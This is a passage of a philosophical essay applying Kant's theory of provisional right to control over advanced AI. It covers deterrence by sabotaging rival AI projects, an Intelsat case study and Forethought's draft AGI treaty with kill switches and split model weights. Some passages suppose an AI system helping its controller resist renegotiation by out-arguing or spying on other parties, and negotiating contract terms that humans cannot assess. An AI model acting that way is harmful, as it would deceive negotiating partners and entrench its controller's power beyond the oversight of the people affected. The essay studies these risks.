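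None of this protects a group using the chips to design a pathogen, since people may stop an attack on themselves whoever owns the tools. But "small pariah states" is a much looser category than terrorists, and the states with the chips would decide who belongs in it. Hendrycks and colleagues also report a correlation of over 95% between the computing power behind a model and its performance on standard tests. The stronger that link, the more a chip embargo amounts to a ban on building advanced AI. An embargo against everyone except those imposing it would then raise the same doubts as any other attempt to stop anyone else from ever having such a system.

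### Sabotage between states

*Superintelligence Strategy* mainly proposes that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They reason that a state that builds superintelligence endangers everyone if it loses control of it and could dominate everyone if it keeps control, so other states will want to disable the project before it succeeds. They also think disabling a project is much easier than protecting it. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and an underground one could take three to five times as long to build. If every state knows this, none will make an open bid for dominance.

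The threats form a ladder:

1. States spy on developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. They secretly spoil training runs, or make chips fail more often.
3. They openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, or delete code.
4. They bomb the data centres or the power plants.
5. They attack many data centres at once, or threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

Kant's permission to resist does not cover most of this, because a foreign training run does not take anything that others possess. *A Kantian Argument for Sovereignty Rights of Indigenous Peoples* (Thomason, 2016) quotes a passage that provides a better basis. In it, Kant holds that a state whose power is growing menacingly wrongs weaker states before it does anything to them (6:346), and that an attack on this ground is legitimate in a state of nature. He had territory in mind, but a state about to build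 superintelligence would be at least as menacing. Only the weaker states could rely on this passage, so a controller that is already ahead could not use it to justify sabotaging the states behind it.

Two years earlier, in *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant had rejected the same policy. He argues that if weaker states announced that they would attack any neighbour that grew too strong, the strong one would attack first (8:384). Hendrycks and colleagues need such an announcement, because the threats they rely on deter only if everyone knows about them. They could answer that a state gains little by striking first if it can't protect its own data centres. That may be right for two states of similar strength, but it is less reassuring once one of them has a system that can find and disable the other's weapons.

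By their account, a state should expect sabotage if any rival believes that its project poses an unacceptable risk. Each state would then be acting on its own judgment, and Kant argues for leaving the state of nature because everyone there does the same. The standoff might be safer than a race, and Kant would probably prefer it to a war, but it would not give the states a common judge.

The threat of sabotage looks easier to defend as a way of getting an agreement on inspections and joint control. Hendrycks and colleagues don't want the standoff to last for decades. They say that the threat gives states leverage to demand inspections, and they suggest off-switches under joint control and AI inspectors that would reveal little more than whether a site was complying. A state could demand that its rival accept inspectors in both states' data centres, with the power to stop both sides. This is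 close to the pressure that Kant lets individuals use. But he says that states have outgrown such compulsion, so it is doubtful that a state may back the demand with bombs or cyberattacks. Trade restrictions would be easier to defend. In any case, the threats must stop when the rival agrees. A state that kept secretly sabotaging its rival's training runs after the inspectors arrived would itself be refusing the agreement.

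Secret attacks also threaten later trust. Kant forbids states at war to use methods that would make trust impossible in a later peace (8:346), and Thomason gives spying and assassination as examples. *Superintelligence Strategy* puts secret sabotage below open cyberattacks on its escalation ladder, partly because training runs are unpredictable and an attack can pass for an ordinary failure. Kant's rule suggests that sabotage is so damaging because it can be mistaken for an ordinary failure. After a few such attacks, engineers would suspect a foreign agent whenever a run went wrong, and nobody would want to let foreign inspectors near the machines. This doesn't make missile strikes better, since they kill people.

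### Kant on founding colonies by force

A controller might leave its rivals alone and still want to impose order on the rest of the world for everybody's good. Kant considers a similar argument for colonies, made by some Europeans who claimed that they could use force, if necessary, to bring nomadic peoples into a civil union. He answers that this would sanction any means to good ends (6:266). He holds that settlers may make a home in a new land without asking only if they stay far enough away not to encroach on anyone. Otherwise they need a contract that doesn't take advantage of the inhabitants' ignorance (6:353). He compares the colonists' argument to that of revolutionaries who want to commit injustice once to make justice secure forever.

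If one person may compel another to enter a civil condition, it is puzzling that settlers could not force nomadic peoples to do so. Milioni's *Nomads, Territory, and the Kantian State* divides the puzzle into two questions: whether nomadic peoples were in a state of nature, and if they were, why settlers could not force them out of it.

The political theorist Anna Stilz (2014) accepts that the peoples Europeans colonized may have had a duty to enter a civil condition. As Milioni reports her argument, no international institution existed that could decide which communities were already in one, so Europeans had no standing to decide it themselves. Khurana reports that Stilz also considers another explanation, that the encounter was avoidable. People have a duty to enter a civil condition with those they cannot avoid living beside, and the settlers could have gone home.

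Milioni objects that Stilz grants the nomads too little, because a duty to form a state would require them to replace their own institutions with something more like European ones, even if no European could enforce that duty. She proposes instead to presume that they were already in a civil condition. Nomads can make laws, settle disputes and enforce the results without owning land, since they too make promises and bring up children and need common rules about both. Kant himself mentions a nomadic people under a head of state (6:324). Milioni admits that the historical Kant may have thought settled life more rightful, and that her reading conflicts with some of what he wrote.

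Her solution fits Kant's remark that states have outgrown compulsion, because it extends protection from compulsion to peoples whom Europeans did not recognise as states. But evidence can rebut a presumption, so a colonist could collect reports of feuds and broken promises and claim that a particular people had no civil condition after all. The two arguments are therefore stronger together, because Stilz's question about who gets to decide would come up again.

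Other readers put the limit elsewhere. Thomason thinks that individuals may compel one another, but that a state sending settlers to gain land and power may not forcibly "civilize" anyone. Flikschuh, in *Kant's Nomads*, resolves the problem by denying that Kant endorsed a universal duty to enter a state. Milioni replies that if the duty belongs only to the European way of life, nomads could not use Kant's framework to make claims against Europeans either. That would be a poor result for people affected by AI, who need to be able to make claims against the controller.

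Almost all outsiders already live under a state, so the controller cannot claim to be rescuing them from lawlessness. It might say that their institutions are too slow or too ignorant to govern AI, which leaves them effectively lawless in that area. Colonists made the same kind of claim about nomads, and the same answer applies, because nobody appointed the controller to judge whose institutions count.

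The avoidable-encounter argument needs some adjustment, because a controller whose system affects people everywhere can't end the contact as colonists could by sailing home. But it can stop some of the uses that affect them, and it started the contact. It may owe these people a common court, but it has a weak case for forcing one on them, especially if it has already chosen the judge.

### Annexation that respects people's rights

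The objection so far has been to using force, but a controller, unlike the colonists, might take over a country without killing anyone, protect everybody's property and run honest courts. Miller, in *Neo-Kantian Theories of Self-Determination*, argues that Kantians find it hard to say what would be wrong with this. For Kant, a state is legitimate if it provides a legal order that settles disputes, even if people don't consent to it. An empire or an annexing neighbour can provide such an order too.

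Kant thought annexation was wrong. He compares a state to a tree with its own roots, and says that grafting it onto another destroys its existence as a moral person (8:344). Miller thinks Kant was implicitly relying on the idea of nations with distinct characters, which modern Kantians want to avoid. Jeremy Waldron, for example, holds that an empire's legal order would settle disputes but would not respect the local people's own view of how to settle them. Miller answers that a local majority might ignore a local minority just as badly.

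Stilz's example is an American annexation of Canada, which would be wrong because Canadians have shaped their institutions together over time. Miller asks why this shared history should protect only peoples who already have a state, and not the Kurds or the Catalans. Stilz later added that most of the people must willingly affirm the political arrangement they live under. Miller thinks this addition abandons Kant, who held that people have a duty to uphold a working state whether they affirm it or not.

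Miller's criticism has less force against a controller that governs by its own charter. Such a controller subjects others to law but not itself, so Kantians can condemn its rule without a theory of what makes a people. The hard case is a coalition that annexes countries and gives every new citizen an equal vote and equal access to the courts. According to Khurana, Ripstein even thinks such annexation is better than colonial rule, because the inhabitants become full members of the enlarged state and can take part in governing it.

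A Kantian can say that the annexed people already had a public authority, and that the coalition abolished it on its private judgment that a larger union would be better. A later vote does not give the coalition the authority it lacked when it acted. Miller would reply, fairly, that this protects whatever borders history happened to leave behind. That may not matter much for judging a controller, because the controller is the newcomer, and a theory that favours existing states is enough to rule out replacing them. Favouring existing states is a real weakness in the theory when people have no state and want one, and they would have to look beyond Kant for help.

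### Bargaining with people who cannot know

Kant leaves settlers the alternative of making contracts, and a controller will make many. His condition that a contract may not exploit ignorance seems demanding, since buyers and sellers use what they know all the time. *Cosmopolitan Exit From the State of Nature* (2020) raises the question of why "let the buyer beware" shouldn't apply to settlers as well.

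That maxim suits a market in which both sides know what a sale is. Nomads who let newcomers use a pasture may not have known that the newcomers took this to mean permanent, exclusive ownership, which Milioni says was far from how nomads understood their own relation to the land. The kind of ignorance seems to matter here, because not knowing what you are giving up is worse than not knowing the going price.

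Suppose a company offers a health ministry free AI doctors for twenty years in return for exclusive access to every patient's records. If the ministry could have negotiated a better deal, that is its own responsibility. But suppose the company also has an unreleased model that can work out from the records which judges and generals are ill, in debt or having affairs. If the company doesn't disclose this, the ministry thinks it is trading medical data when it is giving the company power over public officials. By Kant's standard, the company may not make that bargain, even if the ministry's lawyers read the whole contract.

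The company might answer that describing the model would help its competitors or give criminals ideas. It could still let an examiner whom the ministry trusts test the model in confidence, or agree to a one-year contract that the ministry can end when it learns more. If the company will do neither, it should not sign. Sometimes even the company won't know what its next model can do. It then isn't exploiting anyone's ignorance, but a twenty-year contract would still be a bad idea for the ministry.

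Cases are harder when the company lets its system negotiate. Skilful negotiation is acceptable in itself, but a very capable system might find terms whose consequences no human on the other side could work out. The ministry would then be in much the same position as the nomads, even though it has better lawyers. One remedy would be for the ministry to check the terms with a comparable system, though it might have to rent one from another controller.

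Even a fair contract needs someone to enforce it. Khurana reports Liesbet Vanhaute's point that for Kant a contract's binding force depends on a third party with the power to coerce (6:284). Without one, the stronger side can break its word when it likes. If the contract sends disputes to the courts of the company's home country, the ministry comes under a foreign legal order by signing rather than by being forced, and Khurana worries that contracts can have such a colonising effect. A panel that both sides choose would be fairer, provided it could make the company comply. The company could deposit money in advance for the panel to award, and the ministry could keep the records on its own machines and cut off the company's access if the panel allows it.

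## How provisional control ends or becomes conclusive

When a court opens in the valley, Anna expects the judge to check that she got to the meadow first and then give her the deed. Bert thinks the judge may redraw the boundaries and ignore who was there before. A company or state that has held advanced AI provisionally needs to know which of them is right, because that determines whether its years of holding the system give it any claim to keep it.

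### What a new authority owes to earlier holders

Vujeva points out that Kant's remarks conflict. At 6:256 Kant gives the state only the task of securing what people have. At 6:312 he writes that in the civil condition, law determines what belongs to each person and an adequate power allots it.

Byrd and Hruschka side with the earlier passage and hold that the authority must confirm whatever people properly acquired. Jeremy Waldron and the legal theorist Alan Brudner give the state wide discretion over who gets what and which kind of property there will be. Vujeva thinks this reading brings Kant closer to Hobbes, for whom the state is the source of property.

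Vujeva's own view falls in between. He holds that the legislature must allow property and keep it open to everyone, and that it may make only decisions that all its members could rationally approve. He does not settle how far the history of who held what binds the legislature.

The difficulty with pure confirmation is that there may be nothing definite to confirm. If Anna's stakes never showed how far up the slope her claim went, the judge has to set the boundary. Fresh allotment is hard to square with 6:257, where Kant grants the possessor a rightful presumption that her possession will become rightful. That presumption would have no force if a legislature could ignore it. But a presumption can be overturned for good reasons, so Vujeva's position seems closest to the text, perhaps with more weight on history than he commits to.

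None of these authors discusses AI. Applied to a controller that acquired its machines properly, their views would have roughly these results:

| View | The AI system | Profits already earned | A vote in the new authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrd and Hruschka | The controller keeps its machines and the copies on them, subject to regulation | It keeps them, apart from tax | Holding the system first earns no vote |
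| Waldron, Brudner | It keeps the system only if the authority so decides | The same | The authority decides |
| Vujeva | The authority may turn the system into a public utility, but may not bar this one company from owning AI | It probably keeps them or gets compensation | It gets no more than everyone could approve |

When the state abolishes the estates of churches and knightly orders, Kant requires it to compensate the surviving members (6:324). By analogy, an authority could take over an AI system and pay the controller for its chips without paying for the power the controller gave up.

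In *Theory and Practice*, Kant argues that a great landowner should have one vote on legislation, the same as a small one (8:296). By extension, controlling advanced AI would not entitle a state or company to extra votes, though this is an inference because Kant was writing about citizens. Vujeva's limits also count against a permanent monopoly, since a law that reserved advanced AI for its present controller forever would deny everyone else the possibility of acquiring it.

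### Who could decide for AI

Ripstein's *Three Defects in the State of Nature* distinguishes three branches of public authority, the legislature, the executive and the courts. A company board that writes the rules for its AI system, runs the system and hears the complaints has merged all three. The people affected also do not act through the board.

A single state usually has the three branches of government and can settle whether a company or a public utility runs the system, but only among its own citizens. A coalition of states could be a public authority for its members if it had a legislature that could outvote any one of them and a court whose rulings they had to obey. It would still be one party among others in its relations with non-members.

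A universal association would include everyone, but it may not have enough power. Vujeva notes that Kant is undecided about its form, and a voluntary congress like the one in the *Doctrine of Right* could not stop its members from leaving. The member with the most advanced AI would have the least to fear from leaving.

The most workable answer is probably that control becomes conclusive gradually, between parties that come under common institutions, and stays provisional towards everyone else. A coalition that accepted this would keep its membership open and not treat its rules as final for countries outside it.

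Whether the controller may design the authority depends partly on readiness, which allows the controller to propose a draft but not to choose its own judges. Another test is whether the other parties could adopt something the controller opposes during the founding. The history of Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, shows how hard this test is to meet.

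### Intelsat's interim agreement

In the early 1960s the United States was well ahead in communications satellites and could have built a global network alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States chose an international network because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, influence in developing countries, and a way to forestall a private monopoly by AT&T. To move quickly, it negotiated with a small group of allies and kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the talks. The Europeans expected to have more bargaining power later, so they accepted American dominance in return for a promise to renegotiate.

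The interim agreement opened for signature in Washington on 20 August 1964 and took effect the same day. The UK Foreign Office published its text in 1966 as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*. Nineteen founding signatories were to own the satellites jointly, in proportion to what they paid. COMSAT, a private American company that Congress had authorized in 1962, managed the system under a committee whose members had votes in proportion to their shares.

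The annex gives the United States 61% of the shares, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. (Forethought's figure for the United States is 60.1%, which looks like a slip.) Later members could have at most 17% between them, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. Even if later members took the full 17%, the United States would have kept 50.6%, enough to win any ordinary vote.

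Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and the type of satellite, needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's own vote. The United States needed some allies to pass these, and the allies together could decide nothing without the United States. After a sixty-day deadlock in the committee on certain urgent matters, the margin fell to 8.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them, so their votes and the United States' were then enough, and the Europeans could only delay such a decision.

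What made the agreement interim was its ninth article:

- The committee had to report on definitive arrangements within a year of the first global system starting work, and by 1 January 1969 at the latest. The report had to represent "all shades of opinion".
- The United States had to call a conference within three months of the report.
- The parties were to aim for definitive arrangements in force by 1 January 1970.
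- Whatever form these took, they had to be open to every member state of the International Telecommunication Union, protect the signatories' investment and give all parties a chance to help determine general policy.

There was no expiry date. The interim agreement would stay in force until the definitive one replaced it, however long that took.

### The definitive agreement

The United States proposed its own design early, in an October 1967 paper included in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers*. The design would cap any member's vote at 50% and require a two-thirds majority for every substantive decision. It would keep a single manager, as under the interim rules, and give small members a hearing in an annual assembly. Even with the cap, a member with 50% of the votes could block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority.

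The committee delivered its report in December 1968, just before its deadline. The report is the sixth document in the index of the *Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements for the International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium* (1969). That conference met in Washington in February and March 1969, and the talks continued for two more years. According to Forethought, a preparatory committee reduced the number of rival proposals, a second conference met in early 1970, and Japan and Australia offered a compromise that became the basis for a draft. A final conference agreed on the text in May 1971, and the agreement opened for signature on 20 August.

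The result, printed in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), went well beyond the American proposal. No member of the new Board of Governors could cast more than 40% of the votes, and any excess went to the other governors in equal parts. The board could pass a substantive decision with the support of at least four governors holding two thirds of the votes, or of all but three governors, however many votes they held. The United States could therefore no longer block a decision alone, or even with two allies. Each member also had one vote in each of two wider bodies.

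COMSAT lost its position in stages. It kept technical management under a six-year contract. The board had four years to recommend a permanent structure, the assembly of member states had five years to adopt one, and the new arrangements had to be fully in place by the end of the sixth year.

The agreement could take effect only if two thirds of the interim parties, holding two thirds of the shares, joined within eighteen months of its opening for signature. It took effect on 12 February 1973, eight days before the deadline, and the interim agreement ended. By then more than sixty states had joined, including Algeria, India, Indonesia and Kenya. The Soviet Union had set up a much smaller rival network, Intersputnik.

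### Why the handover worked

The United States gave up its majority voluntarily. It held more than half the shares, so it could have blocked the new agreement from taking effect.

Several things made it easier for the United States to accept a loss of votes. All sides had expected the American lead to shrink. Forethought suggests that the United States cared most about the early choices, above all the type of satellite, and it had already made those. It also needed other countries to host ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. Its investments were protected even if it lost votes.

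The 1964 agreement also made doing nothing awkward, because it set a date for the report and named a government that had to call the conference. The parties met both obligations. But the date for finishing was only an aim, and they missed it by more than three years. The United States kept its majority during that time, so delay under these rules favoured the member that already had the most power.

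The outcome fits Vujeva's account better than either of its rivals. The new rules transferred ownership of the satellites from the signatories, who had held them in shares, to the organisation. They changed how many votes each member had, but protected members' investments by leaving each signatory a financial interest. Under the interim rules, contractors also generally had to disclose inventions from Intelsat's contracts, and members could use these without royalties for the network's equipment under any later arrangement.

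Even so, "definitive" in the treaty did not mean "conclusive" in Kant's sense. A member could leave with three months' notice, so Intelsat was still a congress and not a union. It came closer to a public authority in handling disputes. Member states had to take legal disputes with each other to arbitration if they could not settle them within a reasonable time, and a state that left could not stop a case already under way.

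The most important difference with AI is that the leader's advantage may grow during the interim, if an AI system speeds up the research that improves it. Forethought concedes that the United States might then be less willing to trade later influence for early control. An advanced AI system could also help its controller resist renegotiation by out-arguing the other parties, spying on them or defeating them, whereas satellites gave the Americans no means of resisting theirs.

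Military use is a further problem. The 1971 agreement exempted satellites used solely for national security, and armed forces built their own. A similar provision for AI would exempt the uses other countries have most reason to fear.

The United States depends on allies more for AI than it did for satellites, because the most advanced chips come from Taiwan and the machines that make them come from the Netherlands. This difference favours a handover because it gives those allies bargaining power, but they could lose it if the United States built up its own industry or already had enough chips.

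### Forethought's proposed AGI project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty modelled mainly on Intelsat. Nine founding members would develop AGI together: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members could train very large models only with the project's approval. Other countries, including China, would be welcome to join by buying shares. Countries that stayed out but trained no such models would be "in good standing" and receive a share of the profits and access to some of the project's models. The rest would lose all AI-related trade.

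The United States would have 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Countries in good standing would share 10%, and new members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. Members would vote in proportion to their shares, except for companies, which would have no vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself.

Major decisions, including when to deploy a model, what limits to put on its aims and whether to amend the treaty, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The draft treaty itself includes only the two-thirds vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, those shares would carry no votes, and the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%. Unless the voteless shares counted in the total, it could then make every major decision alone. Under the founders' rule,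 it would also need the agreement of five of the other eight founders. In either case, nobody could make a major decision against it.

The draft is explicitly an interim arrangement. Definitive arrangements are to follow within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner.

Some of this meets Kant's standard quite well. The founders would admit from the start that their rules are temporary. Leaders of every founding country would hold kill switches for the data centres. If technically possible, each country would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, which nobody could unlock without two thirds of the founders. The limits on the system's aims should keep it from being loyal to any one country or person. These measures would give the other founders some way to stop the United States if it tried to keep the system for itself.

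People outside the founding group would have much less protection. Forethought calls the membership unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control. That can be a good reason to start with nine countries, but it doesn't give them authority over the others. The project would decide which countries are in good standing, and so would judge its own disputes with them.

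Peru, for example, would get roughly 0.05% of the shares if it and every other country outside the founding group were in good standing. It would have no seat on the board, because seats would go only to countries with more than 1% of the investment. Intelsat let small members combine their shares to win a seat, but Forethought's proposal has no such rule.

Voting by shares is also harder to justify for the AGI project than it was for Intelsat, whose members mostly voted on equipment they had paid for. The project would in effect make rules for countries that own almost none of it, and Kant's objection to giving a large landowner more votes applies to such rules.

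The timing of the renegotiation is the most serious weakness. Forethought uses a demanding definition of AGI, a system that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The project is then to go on to superintelligence. Five years after AGI, it might have had superintelligence for most of that time, and outsiders might have nothing left to bargain with. The draft also lacks most of what made Intelsat's promise effective. It has nobody assigned to call a conference, no minimum terms for the definitive arrangements and no provision for a missed deadline. If the new arrangements count as a treaty amendment, the United States can veto them.

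The proposal is better than a project run by the United States alone, but it is not yet a reliable promise to submit to a common authority. Holding the renegotiation before AGI and promising every country a say in it would do more to make the promise reliable than adjusting the 52% would.

*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* argues for leaving AGI to companies with shareholders around the world, under government rules and with less risk of expropriation. It presents this as more inclusive and practical than copying Intelsat, especially if AGI comes soon. Wide shareholding would spread the profits, but a shareholder in Lima would gain no part in making the laws that bind her. Protection against expropriation is compatible with provisional right if it means fair compensation, but not if it means that no later authority may take over the system, because that would amount to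 claiming conclusive ownership for the company.

### Interim control that never ends

Kant saw how easily a temporary permission becomes permanent. He allows states to delay restoring the freedom of other states they have acquired, but forbids them to put it off to a day that never comes, "as Augustus used to promise" (8:347). Augustus joked that debtors would pay on the Greek calends, but the Greek calendar had no calends.

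On Messina's view, a controller that promises to hold its system until its rights become fully conclusive has named just such a date.

The solution is to tie the promise to steps that people can take. Twenty countries could set up a court for their disputes over AI, even if perpetual peace may be unattainable. A controller should hand over each decision as soon as some institution can make it on behalf of more of the people affected, even if that institution is far from universal. This fits Kant's reason for allowing delay, that haste might defeat the purpose. A controller could justify waiting a year for a new inspectorate to hire engineers, but not delaying the handover until there is a world republic.

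A deadline helps only if the holder loses something by missing it. Under Intelsat's rules, a missed deadline left the old votes in place. An AI agreement could instead let the project keep running and repairing its existing systems after a missed deadline, but bar it from training a stronger one. Ending all of its powers at once would be reckless, because somebody has to look after the system. Rivals might stall the talks to freeze the project, however. One remedy would be to have arbitrators choose between the parties' final drafts if the talks failed, which would make stalling risky for both sides.

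A trigger starts the renegotiation when a specified event occurs instead of on a fixed date. This suits AI, because nobody knows how fast it will improve. But the controller will usually be the first to know that the event has occurred, and may prefer to deny it. Anthropic and METR could disagree about whether the company's models had crossed a warning threshold even though METR had seen the private figures. Forethought would have an expert committee decide whether AGI has arrived in doubtful cases, but doesn't say who would appoint the committee. A trigger would work better if it came well before AGI, if outsiders could measure it, and if a fixed date applied as well. Forethought's "whichever comes sooner" rule does include a fixed date, though 2045 is very late.

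If no settlement is ever final, it matters even more that later authorities can undo what earlier ones did. Rules that are open to change can still provide some certainty. Intelsat's definitive rules lasted for decades before its members privatised it in 2001. Investors can plan around rules that may change if they know that any change will follow a public procedure and include compensation.

The gains a controller makes while it waits are harder to undo. Suppose a company hands over its system after ten years, as promised, but has meanwhile used it to buy the power stations and train three successors. The new authority would receive the old model and still face the most powerful company in the world. The settlement therefore has to cover what the system produced as well as the system itself, as Intelsat's rule on inventions did for its contracts. Forethought's draft makes a good start by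 giving the project ownership of its models and research. But it would also let the project transfer those rights to a private company by a two-thirds vote, which should not be possible until the definitive arrangements are in force.
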